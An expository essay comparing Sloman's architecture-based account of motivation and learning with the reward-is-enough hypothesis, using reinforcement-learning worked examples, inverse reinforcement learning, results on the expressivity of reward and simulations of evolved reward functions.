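# Does learning in intelligent systems depend on reward? The case for learning driven by architecture

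## The claim and the two accounts of learning

Reward-based learning changes an animal or a machine according to how well its actions turn out. A rat that finds food at the end of a passage takes that passage more readily the next day, and a chess program that wins a game becomes more likely to play the moves that led to the win. Psychologists built much of the twentieth-century study of animal behaviour on this idea. Computer scientists later formalized it mathematically as reinforcement learning, and some now think the pursuit of reward may be enough to produce every kind of intelligence.

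An animal might instead learn something simply because it has a mechanism that learns such things, and the mechanism runs when its conditions are met, much as the pupil of an eye narrows in bright light. The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman argued for this account of some motives and some learning in *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* (2009), a four-page note in an American Philosophical Association newsletter. In the title, "architecture" means the parts of a mind, what each does and how they connect.

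### What Sloman claimed

Sloman defines a motive as a specification of something to do or achieve that can influence behaviour. A robot has the motive of reaching the door if it holds a description of that goal in a form that can make it move. The definition does not include pleasure or benefit, so it leaves open where motives come from. On the common view, an agent takes up a motive because it expects the result to be rewarding or to lead to something rewarding. Sloman proposes instead that a mechanism in the agent can produce a motive whenever the triggering conditions hold, without estimating whether acting on it will benefit the agent.

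Sloman made a weaker and a stronger version of the claim. The weaker version is that some motives and some learning need no reward. He supported it by describing a possible design, which is the right sort of evidence for a claim about what is possible. If the design is coherent, motives do not always have to rest on reward, but this does not show that any child or crow has such a design.

The ambitious version of the claim is that the most important forms of learning in advanced intelligent systems are architecture-based. Sloman called this a conjecture in need of investigation. Confirming it would require knowing how each major kind of learning works and ranking the kinds by importance, but there is no agreed measure of importance for learning. A workable reading is that a form of learning is important if a great deal of later learning depends on it. Learning to see objects or to speak would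 then rank high, unlike learning which of two vending machines is out of order.

The conjecture rests on the premise that a learner seldom knows enough to judge the long-term use of what it might learn. A child pouring water from one cup into another cannot foresee how understanding volume will be useful in twenty years, and so cannot calculate the expected benefit. Sloman argued that the learner has to rely instead on knowledge already gained through evolution, by a designer or by a culture.

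The premise is hard to dispute, but the step from it to learning without reward is less secure, because evolution could have produced the child's behavior in more than one way. It could have produced a mechanism that simply makes the child pour water, or a child who enjoys pouring water because their brain produces a reward for novelty or for getting better at something. The second child would then learn from that reward in the ordinary way. This kind of reward is called intrinsic because the learner computes it internally, with no external benefit attached. Neither child needs any foresight. Sloman's claim is hard to test mainly because these two children are hard to tell apart.

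In the essay *If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?*, Luc Beaudoin still counts architecture-based motivation among the properties that matter to intelligence, alongside working memory, deliberation and learning. Beaudoin did his doctorate under Sloman, so this shows continuity within a school more than independent support.

### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent and an environment. The agent is only the part that makes decisions, and everything else, including the agent's own body, belongs to the environment. At each time step, the agent is in some state, a summary of its situation that is good enough to act on. It picks an action, and the environment responds with a new state and a reward. The reward is a single number that the agent's learning rule treats as a measure of how well the agent is doing. It evaluates what the agent did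 but doesn't indicate what would have been better.

The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. Since a reward now is usually worth more than the same reward later, the standard objective is a discounted sum:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast future rewards lose weight. The value of a state s, written V(s), is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect to collect from s onward if it keeps acting as it does now. A state can have low reward but decent value, as sitting in a dentist's chair does for most people, because the treatment prevents later pain.

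No agent knows the true values at the start, so it estimates them and corrects the estimates as it goes. The correction depends on the prediction error, δ (delta). When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward R,

δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

The first two terms add the reward the agent received to the discounted value of the state it reached, which gives what the step turned out to be worth. The last term is what the agent had expected. If δ is positive, the step went better than expected, and the agent raises its estimate for s. Many systems also use δ to adjust behaviour, making the action just taken more likely when δ is positive and less likely when it is negative.

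Suppose a robot moves from a hall to a corridor and then to its charger, where the run ends. Reaching the charger gives a reward of 10, and every other step gives 0. Let γ be 0.9, let all values start at 0, and let the robot shift each estimate by half the prediction error. On the first run, the step from hall to corridor produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the robot learns nothing from it. The step to the charger produces an error of 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so the value of the corridor rises to 5. On the second run, the step into the corridor produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the value of the hall rises to 2.25, although the robot has never received a reward there. After many runs, the value of the corridor settles at 10 and that of the hall at 9, and the errors shrink to 0. If somebody then disconnects the charger, the step to it produces an error of 0 + 0 − 10 = −10, and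 the value of the corridor begins to fall.

If the charger in the example never gives any reward, every error is 0 and the values never change, however often the robot makes the trip. Purely reward-based learning changes nothing when there is no reward and no prediction of reward.

Real systems rarely learn in only one way. The same robot might also keep a map recording that the corridor comes after the hall, and it could improve the map by comparing the place it expected to reach with the place it reached. That comparison involves an error but no reward. The robot can learn the right answer from the error, whereas it could learn only how well it did from a reward. If the charger were dead, the map would keep improving but the values would stop changing. Because a single machine can contain both kinds of learning, it makes more sense to ask whether a particular learning rule depends on reward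 than whether the whole machine does.

### The reward-is-enough hypothesis

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), all then at the AI company DeepMind, made a much larger claim for this framework in *Reward is enough*. They proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". They opposed the view that each ability has its own objective, such as labelling objects for perception or parsing sentences for language.

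Their main example is a squirrel whose reward is satiation. To keep hunger down in a real wood, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them on wet branches, decide where to store them and remember the places later. It also needs some social intelligence to mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are. The environment is so demanding that this one goal requires all of these abilities, without anyone setting separate tasks for memory or perception.

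In a second example, an agent gets +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To do this well, it might have to learn about tides, since they move pebbles, then use tools and vehicles, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, and eventually set up a company. Silver and colleagues conclude that the choice of reward may matter rather little, because in a rich enough world maximizing almost any reward will require intelligence.

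The argument is a good one because a reward-based account explains why an ability exists. A theory of vision can describe how an animal distinguishes crocodiles from logs, but the animal has the ability because animals without it get eaten. The account also gives abilities a common purpose, which helps explain why they work together. Silver and colleagues cite AlphaZero as evidence that this can work in practice. The program's only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of a game, yet it learned to handle openings, shape, attack and defence in Go as one integrated skill. Earlier programmers had worked on these separately and had trouble combining them. Go is much simpler than the wood a squirrel lives in, and Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are far narrower than anything natural intelligence faces.

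Like Sloman, "Reward is enough" presents a weaker thesis and a stronger one. The weaker thesis is a hypothesis about what intelligence is for, and the paper calls it agnostic about how the agent works inside. The stronger thesis is a conjecture that powerful agents which learn by trial and error to maximise reward will, in practice, develop general intelligence in rich environments. The paper offers no guarantee about how much experience this would take and grants that one can construct environments in which such learning fails.

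The hypothesis and Sloman's modest claim can both be true. A squirrel might be good at maximising satiation overall, yet owe part of its skill to a mechanism that learns without using satiation or any other reward. Silver and colleagues allow for this when they say that an agent may use other signals from experience, such as predictions of what it will observe next, to help it gain reward later. They disagree with Sloman about whether learning itself requires reward. Writing about long streams of experience, they say that "without intermediate feedback, learning is not possible", and by feedback they mean reward. This is close to a truism if it refers only to learning to maximise reward. Sloman denies that it is true of all learning, and the robot's map is already evidence against that broader claim.

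McGill University lecture slides on the paper, also titled *Reward is Enough*, suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" may be a better slogan. That wording would remove much of the disagreement. Sloman accepts goals, since a motive in his sense is a goal, but he objects to the assumption that every goal must motivate the agent through a reward.

Silver and colleagues also allow for innate knowledge. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it can learn about lions, so that knowledge must come from evolution. But they expect innate knowledge to be limited by the agent's capacity and by the difficulty of constructing useful knowledge in advance. A human might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, and might face polar bears or lions, ice or mud, war or locusts, and no brain could hold knowledge of all of these at birth. They argue that richer environments and longer lives shift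 the balance from innate knowledge towards learned knowledge.

This is plausible, but it does not count against Sloman. On his account, a mechanism for learning is inborn, and what it learns can depend entirely on the local environment. A child could have an inborn tendency to study whatever large animals are nearby, and would then learn about bears in one place and lions in another. So even if most knowledge has to come from experience, it does not follow that reward has to steer the learning.

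### Three things that people call reward

Much of the disagreement between the two camps is hard to pin down because the word "reward" covers three different things.

In everyday speech, a reward is a payoff, meaning something in the world that benefits the individual, such as food (the squirrel's nut), praise or safety. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a signal inside the learner, the number R in the formulas above. By convention, the process that computes this signal counts as part of the environment, even when it happens inside the body, because it defines the agent's task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. Payoffs and signals can occur separately. An animal may eat something nourishing that its brain does not register as good, and saccharin tastes sweet but provides no nourishment. From here on, "reward" means the signal and "payoff" means the thing in the world.

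In the remaining sense, reward is a utility that an observer, such as an economist or a biologist, uses to describe an animal's behaviour: a quantity that the animal's choices would maximise. Nothing in the animal need correspond to it. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that in principle one can encode any behaviour as the maximisation of a reward chosen to induce it. In the extreme case, if the reward is always zero, every possible behaviour is optimal. Choosing a reward function after the fact to fit the behaviour redescribes that behaviour but explains nothing about how the learning happened.

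Silver and colleagues say they intend a much stronger claim, that many abilities will arise in the service of one simple reward that nobody tailored to those abilities. But their text uses "reward" in more than one sense. On one page the squirrel's reward is satiation, and on another it could equally be survival time, freedom from pain or reproductive success. A squirrel's brain may well register hunger and pain, but it has no way to measure reproductive success, which depends mostly on events after the relevant decisions and partly on events after the squirrel's death.

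Evolution keeps some learners and discards others according to their fitness, or reproductive success. Silver and colleagues suggest treating reproductive success as one possible reward signal, and add that an individual brain may learn from an internal reward that serves fitness without being identical to it. Simulations in which the rewards themselves evolve provide examples of this arrangement. But fitness acts on whole animals across generations, through which of them leave descendants, while reward changes what a single learner will do next within its own life. So the reply that evolution "rewarded" the mechanism Sloman has in mind does not refute his claim that an individual with this mechanism learns without receiving a reward for it. He can agree that such mechanisms exist because they helped ancestors to reproduce.

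For the same reason, a trait can benefit the genome without benefiting the individual. A honeybee worker that stings a mammal usually dies, but the behaviour persists because it protects a colony of relatives who carry the same genes. A learning mechanism could likewise spread even if it used the individual's time and energy and exposed it to some danger.

An architecture-based mechanism is "fixed" only in the sense that it runs whenever its conditions hold, whether or not a payoff follows. It can still change over a lifetime, since Sloman allowed learning and development to alter the mechanisms that generate motives. This makes some cases awkward to classify. Someone who first learned to read for sweets may, years later, pick up new words from every page without expecting sweets. If no reward, not even an internal one, steers the later learning, then that learning is architecture-based,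 even though reward helped to build the mechanism behind it.

### Four ways to test a case

Neither Sloman nor Silver and colleagues offer a procedure for deciding whether a given piece of learning depends on reward. Four kinds of evidence are relevant, and they differ considerably in what they can show.

In the removal test, which is the oldest and simplest, an experimenter takes away every payoff and checks whether learning still happens. If it does, the learner did not need food, praise or safety to learn, which refutes the crudest versions of the reward theory. The test does not rule out intrinsic reward, because taking away food does not stop an animal from finding a new place interesting. Removing every payoff is also difficult, since a cage door that opens or a familiar companion nearby may count as one. If the animal shows no learning, the result is ambiguous, because an animal with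 nothing to gain may have learned but have no reason to show it.

Intrinsic reward has to be tested inside the learner. The blocking test does this by disabling the internal signal that researchers think carries reward, with a drug, a lesion or a method for silencing particular cells. In mammals the usual candidate is dopamine, a chemical messenger whose brief bursts behave in many experiments much like the prediction error δ. If learning continues, it did not depend on that signal, though it may have depended on another signal that was left intact. A loss of learning is often not enough to show that reward was driving it, because dopamine also affects movement and motivation, and an animal that hardly moves will not learn much about a maze. A chemical can also act as a switch that permits learning, which is not a reward because it doesn't grade anything as better or worse.

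The substitution test leaves the reward signal working and changes what earns it. If an animal or program learns different things when A is rewarded than when B is, and the difference follows the reward, then reward is shaping what it learns. This is the most direct positive evidence for the reward account. A null result is harder to interpret, because the new reward may have been too weak or the learner may have been incapable of the alternative. Silver and colleagues also predict that very different rewards will produce many of the same abilities, such as memory and planning in both the pebble collector and the squirrel, so finding the same general ability under two rewards does not count against their view. A null result counts against it only when the specific content learned, such as a particular song or route, stays the same after the reward changes.

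For machines, it is better to read the learning rule and see whether a reward enters it. This can settle the matter outright. In the charger example, the rule for the values contains R and the rule for the map does not. Some judgement is still needed, because a programmer can put a minus sign in front of any error and call the result a reward. The test is whether the number only grades an attempt, or whether the rule has access to the correct answer and computes a correction from it. The larger limitation is that inspection covers only the machine inspected. A program that learns without reward shows that such learning is possible, which was Sloman's modest claim. It does not show whether a bird or a child learns by the same rule, and nobody can yet work out their learning rules by examining their brain tissue.

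## Sloman's machine that copies what it sees

Sloman supported his weaker claim by describing a simple machine. Its perceptual system produces descriptions of nearby events and keeps them for a while. A copying mechanism takes one of these descriptions, sometimes alters it, and puts the result into a store of desires. A planner picks a desire from the store and looks for actions that would fulfil it. The machine records the effects of its actions, and the planner can use that record in later plans.

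Suppose the machine watches somebody push a ball off a table. The perceptual system stores a description of the push, the roll and the fall, and the copying mechanism adds "the ball falls off the table" to the store of desires. This is a desire only in the thin sense in which Sloman defines a motive. The planner works out that the arm must reach the ball and push it. If the push is too soft and the ball stops short of the edge, the machine records how far a ball rolls after a push of that strength. The machine never estimates whether getting the ball onto the floor is worthwhile.

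The copying mechanism is somewhat like a reflex, because it runs whenever there is a recent event to copy. But it produces a goal instead of a movement, which makes the machine's behaviour much more flexible. A puff of air makes the eyelid close whether or not that is useful, while a machine with a goal can choose how to achieve it. If a chair blocks the way to the table, the machine can plan to go around it, use the other arm or tilt the table. It can also keep the goal until the ball is within reach, or drop it when something more urgent comes up.

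Sloman also listed ways the copying mechanism could vary what it copies. It could produce a desire to undo the event, to reverse it, to prevent it, or to make the same thing happen to a different object. Each would teach the machine something that repetition would not. Trying to undo a fall works for a ball but not for an egg, so the machine would find out which changes are permanent. To prevent a fall, it has to predict where the ball is going and act before the ball reaches the edge. If it pushes a cup instead of a ball, it can find out which effects come from pushing and which from the ball being round.

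### A worked example with nine effects

To take an example that is not Sloman's own, suppose the machine can push, drop or squeeze a ball, a cup or a sponge. That gives nine combinations of action and object, each with one effect to learn. The machine starts with a table of nine empty entries, and its only learning rule is to record the effect of each action in the entry for that action and object. Assume the planner always manages to carry out the action.

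If the copying mechanism makes only exact copies, the machine learns very little. After seeing someone push the ball, it pushes the ball, sees itself do so, copies that event and pushes the ball again. It only ever fills one of the nine entries.

Now let the copying mechanism alter both the action and the object, so that each new motive is equally likely to be any of the nine combinations. The chance that one motive misses a particular entry is 8/9, and the chance that 18 motives in a row all miss it is (8/9)^18, or about 0.12. The expected number of entries filled after 18 motives is therefore

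9 × (1 − (8/9)^18) ≈ 7.9

Filling the whole table takes about 25 motives on average, because late in the process most motives repeat something the machine has already tried. The learning rule contains no reward. If somebody gave the machine ten points each time it squeezed the sponge, the points would not change which entries it filled or what it wrote in them.

The mechanism would also work if it changed either the action or the object but never both at once. After seeing a person push a ball, the machine could then go directly only to the other two actions on the ball or to pushing the other two objects. But it also perceives its own actions and can copy those, so it could reach all nine combinations in two steps.

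The example is easy partly because there are so few combinations. With 100 actions and 1,000 objects there would be 100,000, and 18 random motives would cover about 18 of them. A machine in a real kitchen would need a bias towards combinations worth knowing about. Copying recent events provides one, since what people nearby are doing with the objects around them is more likely to matter than a random pairing. This illustrates Sloman's point that a learner has to rely on knowledge it did not work out for itself. The machine benefits from its designer's knowledge that local events are a good guide, without having that knowledge itself.

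### Could the machine be maximising a reward after all?

A defender of the reward account could reply that the machine maximises a reward of 1 for each desire it fulfils. This fits its behaviour quite well, since the planner looks for ways to fulfil desires.

One way to test the reply is to build the reward into the machine. An engineer could add a counter that goes up by 1 whenever the machine fulfils a desire. If no other part of the machine uses the counter, the machine behaves and learns exactly as it did before, so its learning does not depend on the counter.

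Suppose the engineer then connects the counter to the copying mechanism, so that the kinds of desire that have earned points become more common. If the planner can fail, some desires are easier to fulfil than others, and the machine will form more of the easy ones. It might end up pushing the nearest ball over and over while most of its table stays empty. Sloman's machine does not come to favour easy desires, and it learns as much from a push that fails as from one that succeeds. So "it maximises fulfilled desires" describes both machines, even though they learn differently, and an observer could tell them apart by watching which desires they form over time.

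The reply also assumes the copying mechanism is already there. The machine can earn a point for fulfilling a desire only after it has one, and the proposed reward does not explain where the desire came from.

A copying mechanism that checks the table and skips any combination already tried is harder to classify. It would fill all nine entries with nine motives, and it looks a lot like a machine that finds novelty rewarding. If it always skips filled entries, it is following a fixed instruction, and no score from earlier attempts affects what it does next. If it instead became more likely to use whichever alterations had recently led to new entries, it would be learning from an intrinsic reward. The two could be very hard to distinguish from outside.

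### Why some reward nearly always fits

The reward of 1 per fulfilled desire is only one of many that fit the machine. The same problem is well known in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal. The main difficulty, which Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. They suggested choosing the function that best separates the observed behaviour from worse alternatives. This gives a usable answer, but the choice depends on the analyst's convention, so it is not evidence that the animal or machine contains that reward.

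Besides the constant reward, lecture slides by Mario Martin list alternatives such as multiplying every reward by 5, which doesn't change which behaviour is best. The slides also mention shaping, which adds extra rewards along the way. The standard form of shaping assigns a number Φ (phi) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for an amount that depends on the starting state, which no action can change.

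In the example of the robot that travels from a hall to a corridor and then to its charger, the original rewards were 0 for entering the corridor and 10 for reaching the charger, which made the hall worth 9. If Φ is 4 for the corridor and 0 for the hall and charger, the robot instead receives 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for entering the corridor and 10 − 4 = 6 for reaching the charger. The hall is then worth 3.6 + 0.9 × 6, which is still 9. Someone who watched only the trained robot could not tell which rewards it had received. Training would differ, however, because the first trip into the corridor produces a prediction error of 3.6 under the new rewards and 0 under the old ones. Finished behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how the learning happened, and the course of learning is a better guide.

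More data can narrow the set of possible rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch confirm that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, and then study agents whose objective also favours some randomness in their choices. Such an agent takes the better of two actions more often but not always, and how often it does so indicates how much better that action is. An observer who sees the agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can recover the reward up to a constant. But this method assumes that the agent is maximising a reward. If it were applied to Sloman's machine, it could still produce a reward function, but that function would correspond to nothing in the machine.

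### What rewards can and cannot express

Silver and colleagues concede that a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour, but whether this is formally true depends on what information the reward may use.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. They imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a reward that will make a learning agent, Bob, perform a task. The task may be a set of acceptable policies (rules that each give an action for every state), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of particular courses of events. Abel and colleagues prove that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

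Their simplest example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is just the agent's position. Alice would accept a policy of always going left, always going right, always going up or always going down. For all four policies to be optimal, the reward has to make all four directions equally good in every square. But then a policy that goes left in one square and up in the next is also optimal, and Alice does not want that. The same problem appears with two states and two actions when the task is to choose a different action in each state. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes it optimal to choose the same action in both states.

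Such cases are common. Abel and colleagues randomly sampled sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition they tried, they found some sets that no reward could express. Rewards could express a smaller share of the sets when the policies within them were less alike. They also found that a task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them.

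These results only partly limit redescription, because they concern sets and rankings of policies, and an observer redescribing an animal usually has only one course of behaviour to fit. A reward of 1 for each thing the animal did and 0 for anything else will normally fit it. The grid task also becomes expressible if the state includes the direction of the last move, because the reward can then be 1 for repeating that direction. An observer can redescribe Sloman's machine in the same way, by including its store of desires in the state.

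In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which goals a reward can express. They examined an older hypothesis by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, that all goals can be thought of as maximising expected cumulative reward. That hypothesis is about goals, while the reward-is-enough hypothesis is about the abilities that arise from pursuing a goal. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories (everything the agent has observed and done) and between gambles that lead to different histories.

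They take four conditions on preferences from the economic theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: the preferences compare any two options, though they may rank them equal.
- Transitivity: the preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: somebody who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
- Continuity: if the apple is best and the chocolate worst, some weighting of the coin makes a toss between them exactly as good as a certain banana.

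Preferences that meet these conditions can be represented by assigning each history a number u, such that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected u. The reward for each step is then the change in u. For example, if a step raises u from 3 to 4, its reward is 1. In general, this reward depends on the whole history, so the agent would have to remember all of it to calculate the reward. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited resources might not be able to.

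For a Markov reward the preferences must meet one more condition, which fixes how an earlier event affects the comparison between what comes after it. Putting a step t at the start of two histories must multiply the difference in their worth by a factor γ(t) that depends only on t. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five conditions exactly when there is a reward r such that

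u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Choosing a different action in each state breaks the fifth condition, because the better action in the second state depends on the action taken in the first.

Neither set of results is about learning. A reward function can exist mathematically even if no part of the agent receives or calculates it, and under the first four conditions the agent may never be able to calculate it. Abel and colleagues say that they set aside the role of reward in shaping the learning process. Sloman's claim is about that role, so these theorems could not refute it even if a reward could express every goal. The tasks that no reward can express don't support him much either, since a machine that learns entirely from reward may be unable to learn them.

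### Whether the reward hypothesis can fail

If some reward nearly always fits, the reward-is-enough hypothesis may explain nothing. Roitblat (2021) makes this charge in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, arguing that the hypothesis defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success at goals by reward, and then explains intelligence as reward maximisation. He compares this to the doctor in Molière who says opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

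Roitblat also recalls Noam Chomsky's criticism of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. If somebody looks at a painting and says "Dutch", a behaviourist can suppose that the person was once rewarded for saying "Dutch" when some feature of the painting was present. The behaviourist could make the same kind of supposition if the person had said "hideous" or suggested lunch. Because this account fits every possible remark, it doesn't help predict which one the person will make.

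Silver and colleagues can answer that they make a stronger claim than this, about one simple reward that nobody tailored to the abilities. That answer is fair, provided that somebody names the reward before looking at the behaviour. If a squirrel's only reward is satiation, the hypothesis predicts that its memory and its handling of nuts will serve satiation, which could turn out to be false. The same standard rules out the reward of 1 per fulfilled desire, because the defender chose it after seeing how Sloman's machine works. A reward fixed in advance, such as battery charge, would be a real test, and the machine might well fail it by letting its battery run flat while it drops sponges.

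In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) uses entrepreneurs to show the problem with stretching the reward to cover awkward cases. Glukhov thinks their expected gains from innovation are typically negligible or slightly negative. One can add a sense of calling or personal fulfilment to their reward until the total is positive, but then, Glukhov argues, nobody can say what the entrepreneurs are maximising or how they know they are maximising it. One could do the same for a language model that learns to predict the next word, by calling each correct prediction a reward.

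Roitblat's other objection is closer to Sloman's concerns. He argues that rewards select among the available alternatives but do not create them. AlphaZero learned Go from wins and losses, but its designers gave it the rules, a way of representing the board and a method for searching through possible moves, so it never had to discover that it was playing a game. In Sloman's machine, the copying mechanism supplies the alternatives. The separate rule for recording effects shows that learning can happen without reward. The copying mechanism alone does not show this, because a reward could still select among the alternatives afterwards.

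The two accounts could differ in practice over imitation. Silver and colleagues speculate that reward could drive an agent to learn from others simply by observing them as part of its environment. They include cases with no other agent, such as getting the idea of a bridge from a log that has fallen across a stream. Sloman's machine could copy the log too, since it copies events regardless of who caused them. But an agent that copies for reward should gradually stop copying what never brings reward, while Sloman's machine would carry on. Children's copying of useless actions is therefore relevant, although a child who finds copying rewarding in itself would also carry on.

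### When one number is too few

In *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) object to the hypothesis for a different reason. They argue that a single number cannot adequately represent the often conflicting demands on an animal, which include hunger, thirst, pain, reproduction and social norms. They propose vector rewards, which have a separate number for each objective.

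A single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, as Silver and colleagues said, but a weighted sum cannot pick out every reasonable compromise. Suppose a taxi has a fast route that scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, a safe route that scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and a balanced route that scores 4 for both. For any weights that add up to 1, the balanced route scores 4 and at least one of the others scores 5 or more. An agent choosing by the weighted sum will therefore never take the balanced route, though a passenger who wants at least some speed and some safety would. A single reward also fixes the weights in advance, whereas an agent with a separate number for each objective can learn about objectives that it might need to prioritize later.

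Bowling and colleagues show that similar goals, such as maximising one quantity while keeping another above a limit, can violate independence and continuity. The theorem is consistent with concluding either that such goals are not fully rational or that the conditions are too strict.

Sloman's objection would remain even if Vamplew and colleagues were completely right on this point. Their agent has more measures of how well it is doing, but it still learns from them, whereas the recording rule in Sloman's machine uses no such measures. Vamplew and colleagues come closer to his view when they observe that evolution has given organisms several learning systems as well as several objectives, but they do not ask whether some of those systems work without reward.

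### Architectures that grow

The machine described so far is seriously limited because its parts never change. It fills its table but keeps forming motives in the same way. Two years before his note on motivation, Sloman and the biologist Jackie Chappell had proposed a more ambitious architecture that grows itself, in *Natural and Artificial Meta-Configured Altricial Information-Processing Systems* (2007). Genes provide what they call meta-competences, abilities to acquire further abilities, which operate largely through play and exploration. The learner develops new ways of representing things in the world, beyond the links between its own movements and sensations, so its learning can advance in jumps.

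In the toy example, such a machine might notice that squeezing changes the sponge but not the cup, and form the concept of a soft object. It could then form motives that were impossible before, such as finding something soft to put under a falling cup. These motives depend on what the machine learned earlier, when nothing in the machine or its learning rule could have assessed how useful that learning would be.

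Sloman (2020), in *Varieties Of Evolved Forms Of Consciousness, Including Mathematical Consciousness*, calls the later version of this work the Meta-Configured Genome theory, which he describes as tentative and incomplete. He gives an example of why it can help to spread decisions over time. An animal building a shelter may not know whether the winter will be cold enough to justify insulating it. It can remember where insulating material is, collect food instead, and go back for the material only if the temperature drops. In a mild year it never uses the information. A reward learner could also learn to do this after enough winters, so the example shows why storing such information is useful but not what makes the animal store it.

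Growth of this kind would make architecture-based learning more important, because much later learning would depend on it. For now, both this growth and the simple machine are theoretical possibilities. The copying machine shows that a system can form motives and learn from acting on them without any reward, because an engineer could build every step of it. How often evolution has used such a design depends partly on drawbacks that the design leaves out, including the time and energy spent on useless motives and the danger of copying the wrong thing.

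## Simulated creatures whose rewards evolved

Sloman's machine forms motives without using a reward, but the child who pours water from cup to cup may still be learning from one if evolution made pouring enjoyable. This is the strongest reply to Sloman because it shares his premise that the child lacks foresight and must rely on knowledge gained by evolution. The only difference is that this knowledge takes the form of a reward instead of a ready-made goal.

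In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) expressed this idea mathematically and tested it in simulation. The paper appeared in the same year as Sloman's note and does not discuss it.

### The optimal reward

The framework distinguishes fitness, a score for a creature's whole life, from the reward its learning rule receives. To find out which reward function evolution would favour for a particular kind of learner, one can give the learner each candidate function, let it live in many different environments and average its fitness across those lives. The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest average.

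In symbols, let A be the learner, r a reward function from the set R that the learner could use, and E an environment drawn at random from a distribution P. Let h be the history of everything that happens when A learns from r in E, and F(h) the fitness of that history. Then the optimal reward is

r* = arg max over r in R of 𝔼[F(h)]

𝔼 is the average over environments and over the chance events in each life, and "arg max" selects the r that makes this average largest. The definition includes the learner A, so a different learner may have a different optimal reward. If R includes a reward that copies fitness, the optimal reward can't do worse than that one, so the experiments mainly show how much better the optimal reward does and what it rewards.

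### A world with food and water

In the first experiment, the creature lives on a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. One corner has food and another has water, and these corners change from one life to the next but not within a life. Eating relieves hunger for a single step. Drinking relieves thirst for about ten steps on average, because a creature that has drunk becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. A thirsty creature cannot eat. Fitness goes up by 1 for every step on which the creature is not hungry, and drinking itself adds nothing.

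The creature learns by Q-learning, which estimates value much as in the charger example but keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, over lives of 75,000 steps. They tuned the learning rate and the amount of random exploration separately for each reward function, because a single setting might have suited some better than others.

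The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and large positive rewards for being fed. Since the creature is hungry on nearly every step, the difference of 0.04 between the first two numbers works as a penalty for thirst. A fitness-based reward distinguishes only between fed and hungry. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04 and fell quickly on either side. With some other rewards the creature was thirsty far less often, but it spent so much effort on drinking that it ate too little.

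A creature rewarded only for eating could in principle learn to drink, because value would spread backwards from the food to the water, as it spread from the charger to the hall. But this takes many trips, and the creature's fitness depends on how well it eats throughout its life, including while it is still learning. A penalty for thirst makes drinking worthwhile straight away.

Creatures that were rewarded for food and given exactly 0 for everything else did very poorly, probably because a creature's estimates of its actions' values all start near 0. If the penalty for hunger is 0.05 and the learning rate is 0.5, trying an action once lowers its estimate from 0 to about −0.025, so the creature next tries actions it has not yet tried. With no penalty, the estimates barely change until the creature happens to find food. A small constant penalty therefore makes the creature explore without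 rewarding exploration directly.

### Boxes that are empty at first

The second experiment comes closer to play. Two corners of the same grid contain boxes, and the creature has to open a closed box and eat on the next step, while the box is half open, before the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. Only eating adds to fitness. In one version, closed boxes always contain food. In the other, creatures live for 20,000 steps and the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000, so nothing a creature does in the first half of its life can directly add to its fitness.

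Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on hunger and on the state of the boxes. In the version with the empty boxes, the best function gave a reward of −0.05 for most hungry states but only −0.01 when a box was half open. It gave 0.5 for being fed with both boxes open and 0.3 with one open. The creature therefore learned to find and open boxes during the first half of its life. When food appeared, it began eating at a nearly constant rate, whereas a creature with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

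The discounted sum from the first section explains the difference. The discount factor was 0.99, and the best fitness-based reward gave −0.01 for every hungry step. While the boxes are empty, every course of action is therefore worth −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1, and the creature has no reason to prefer one to another. Under the best reward, never opening a box is worth −0.05/(1 − 0.99) = −5, and each half-open box improves on this by 0.04 before discounting, which is small but enough for the learning rule to use.

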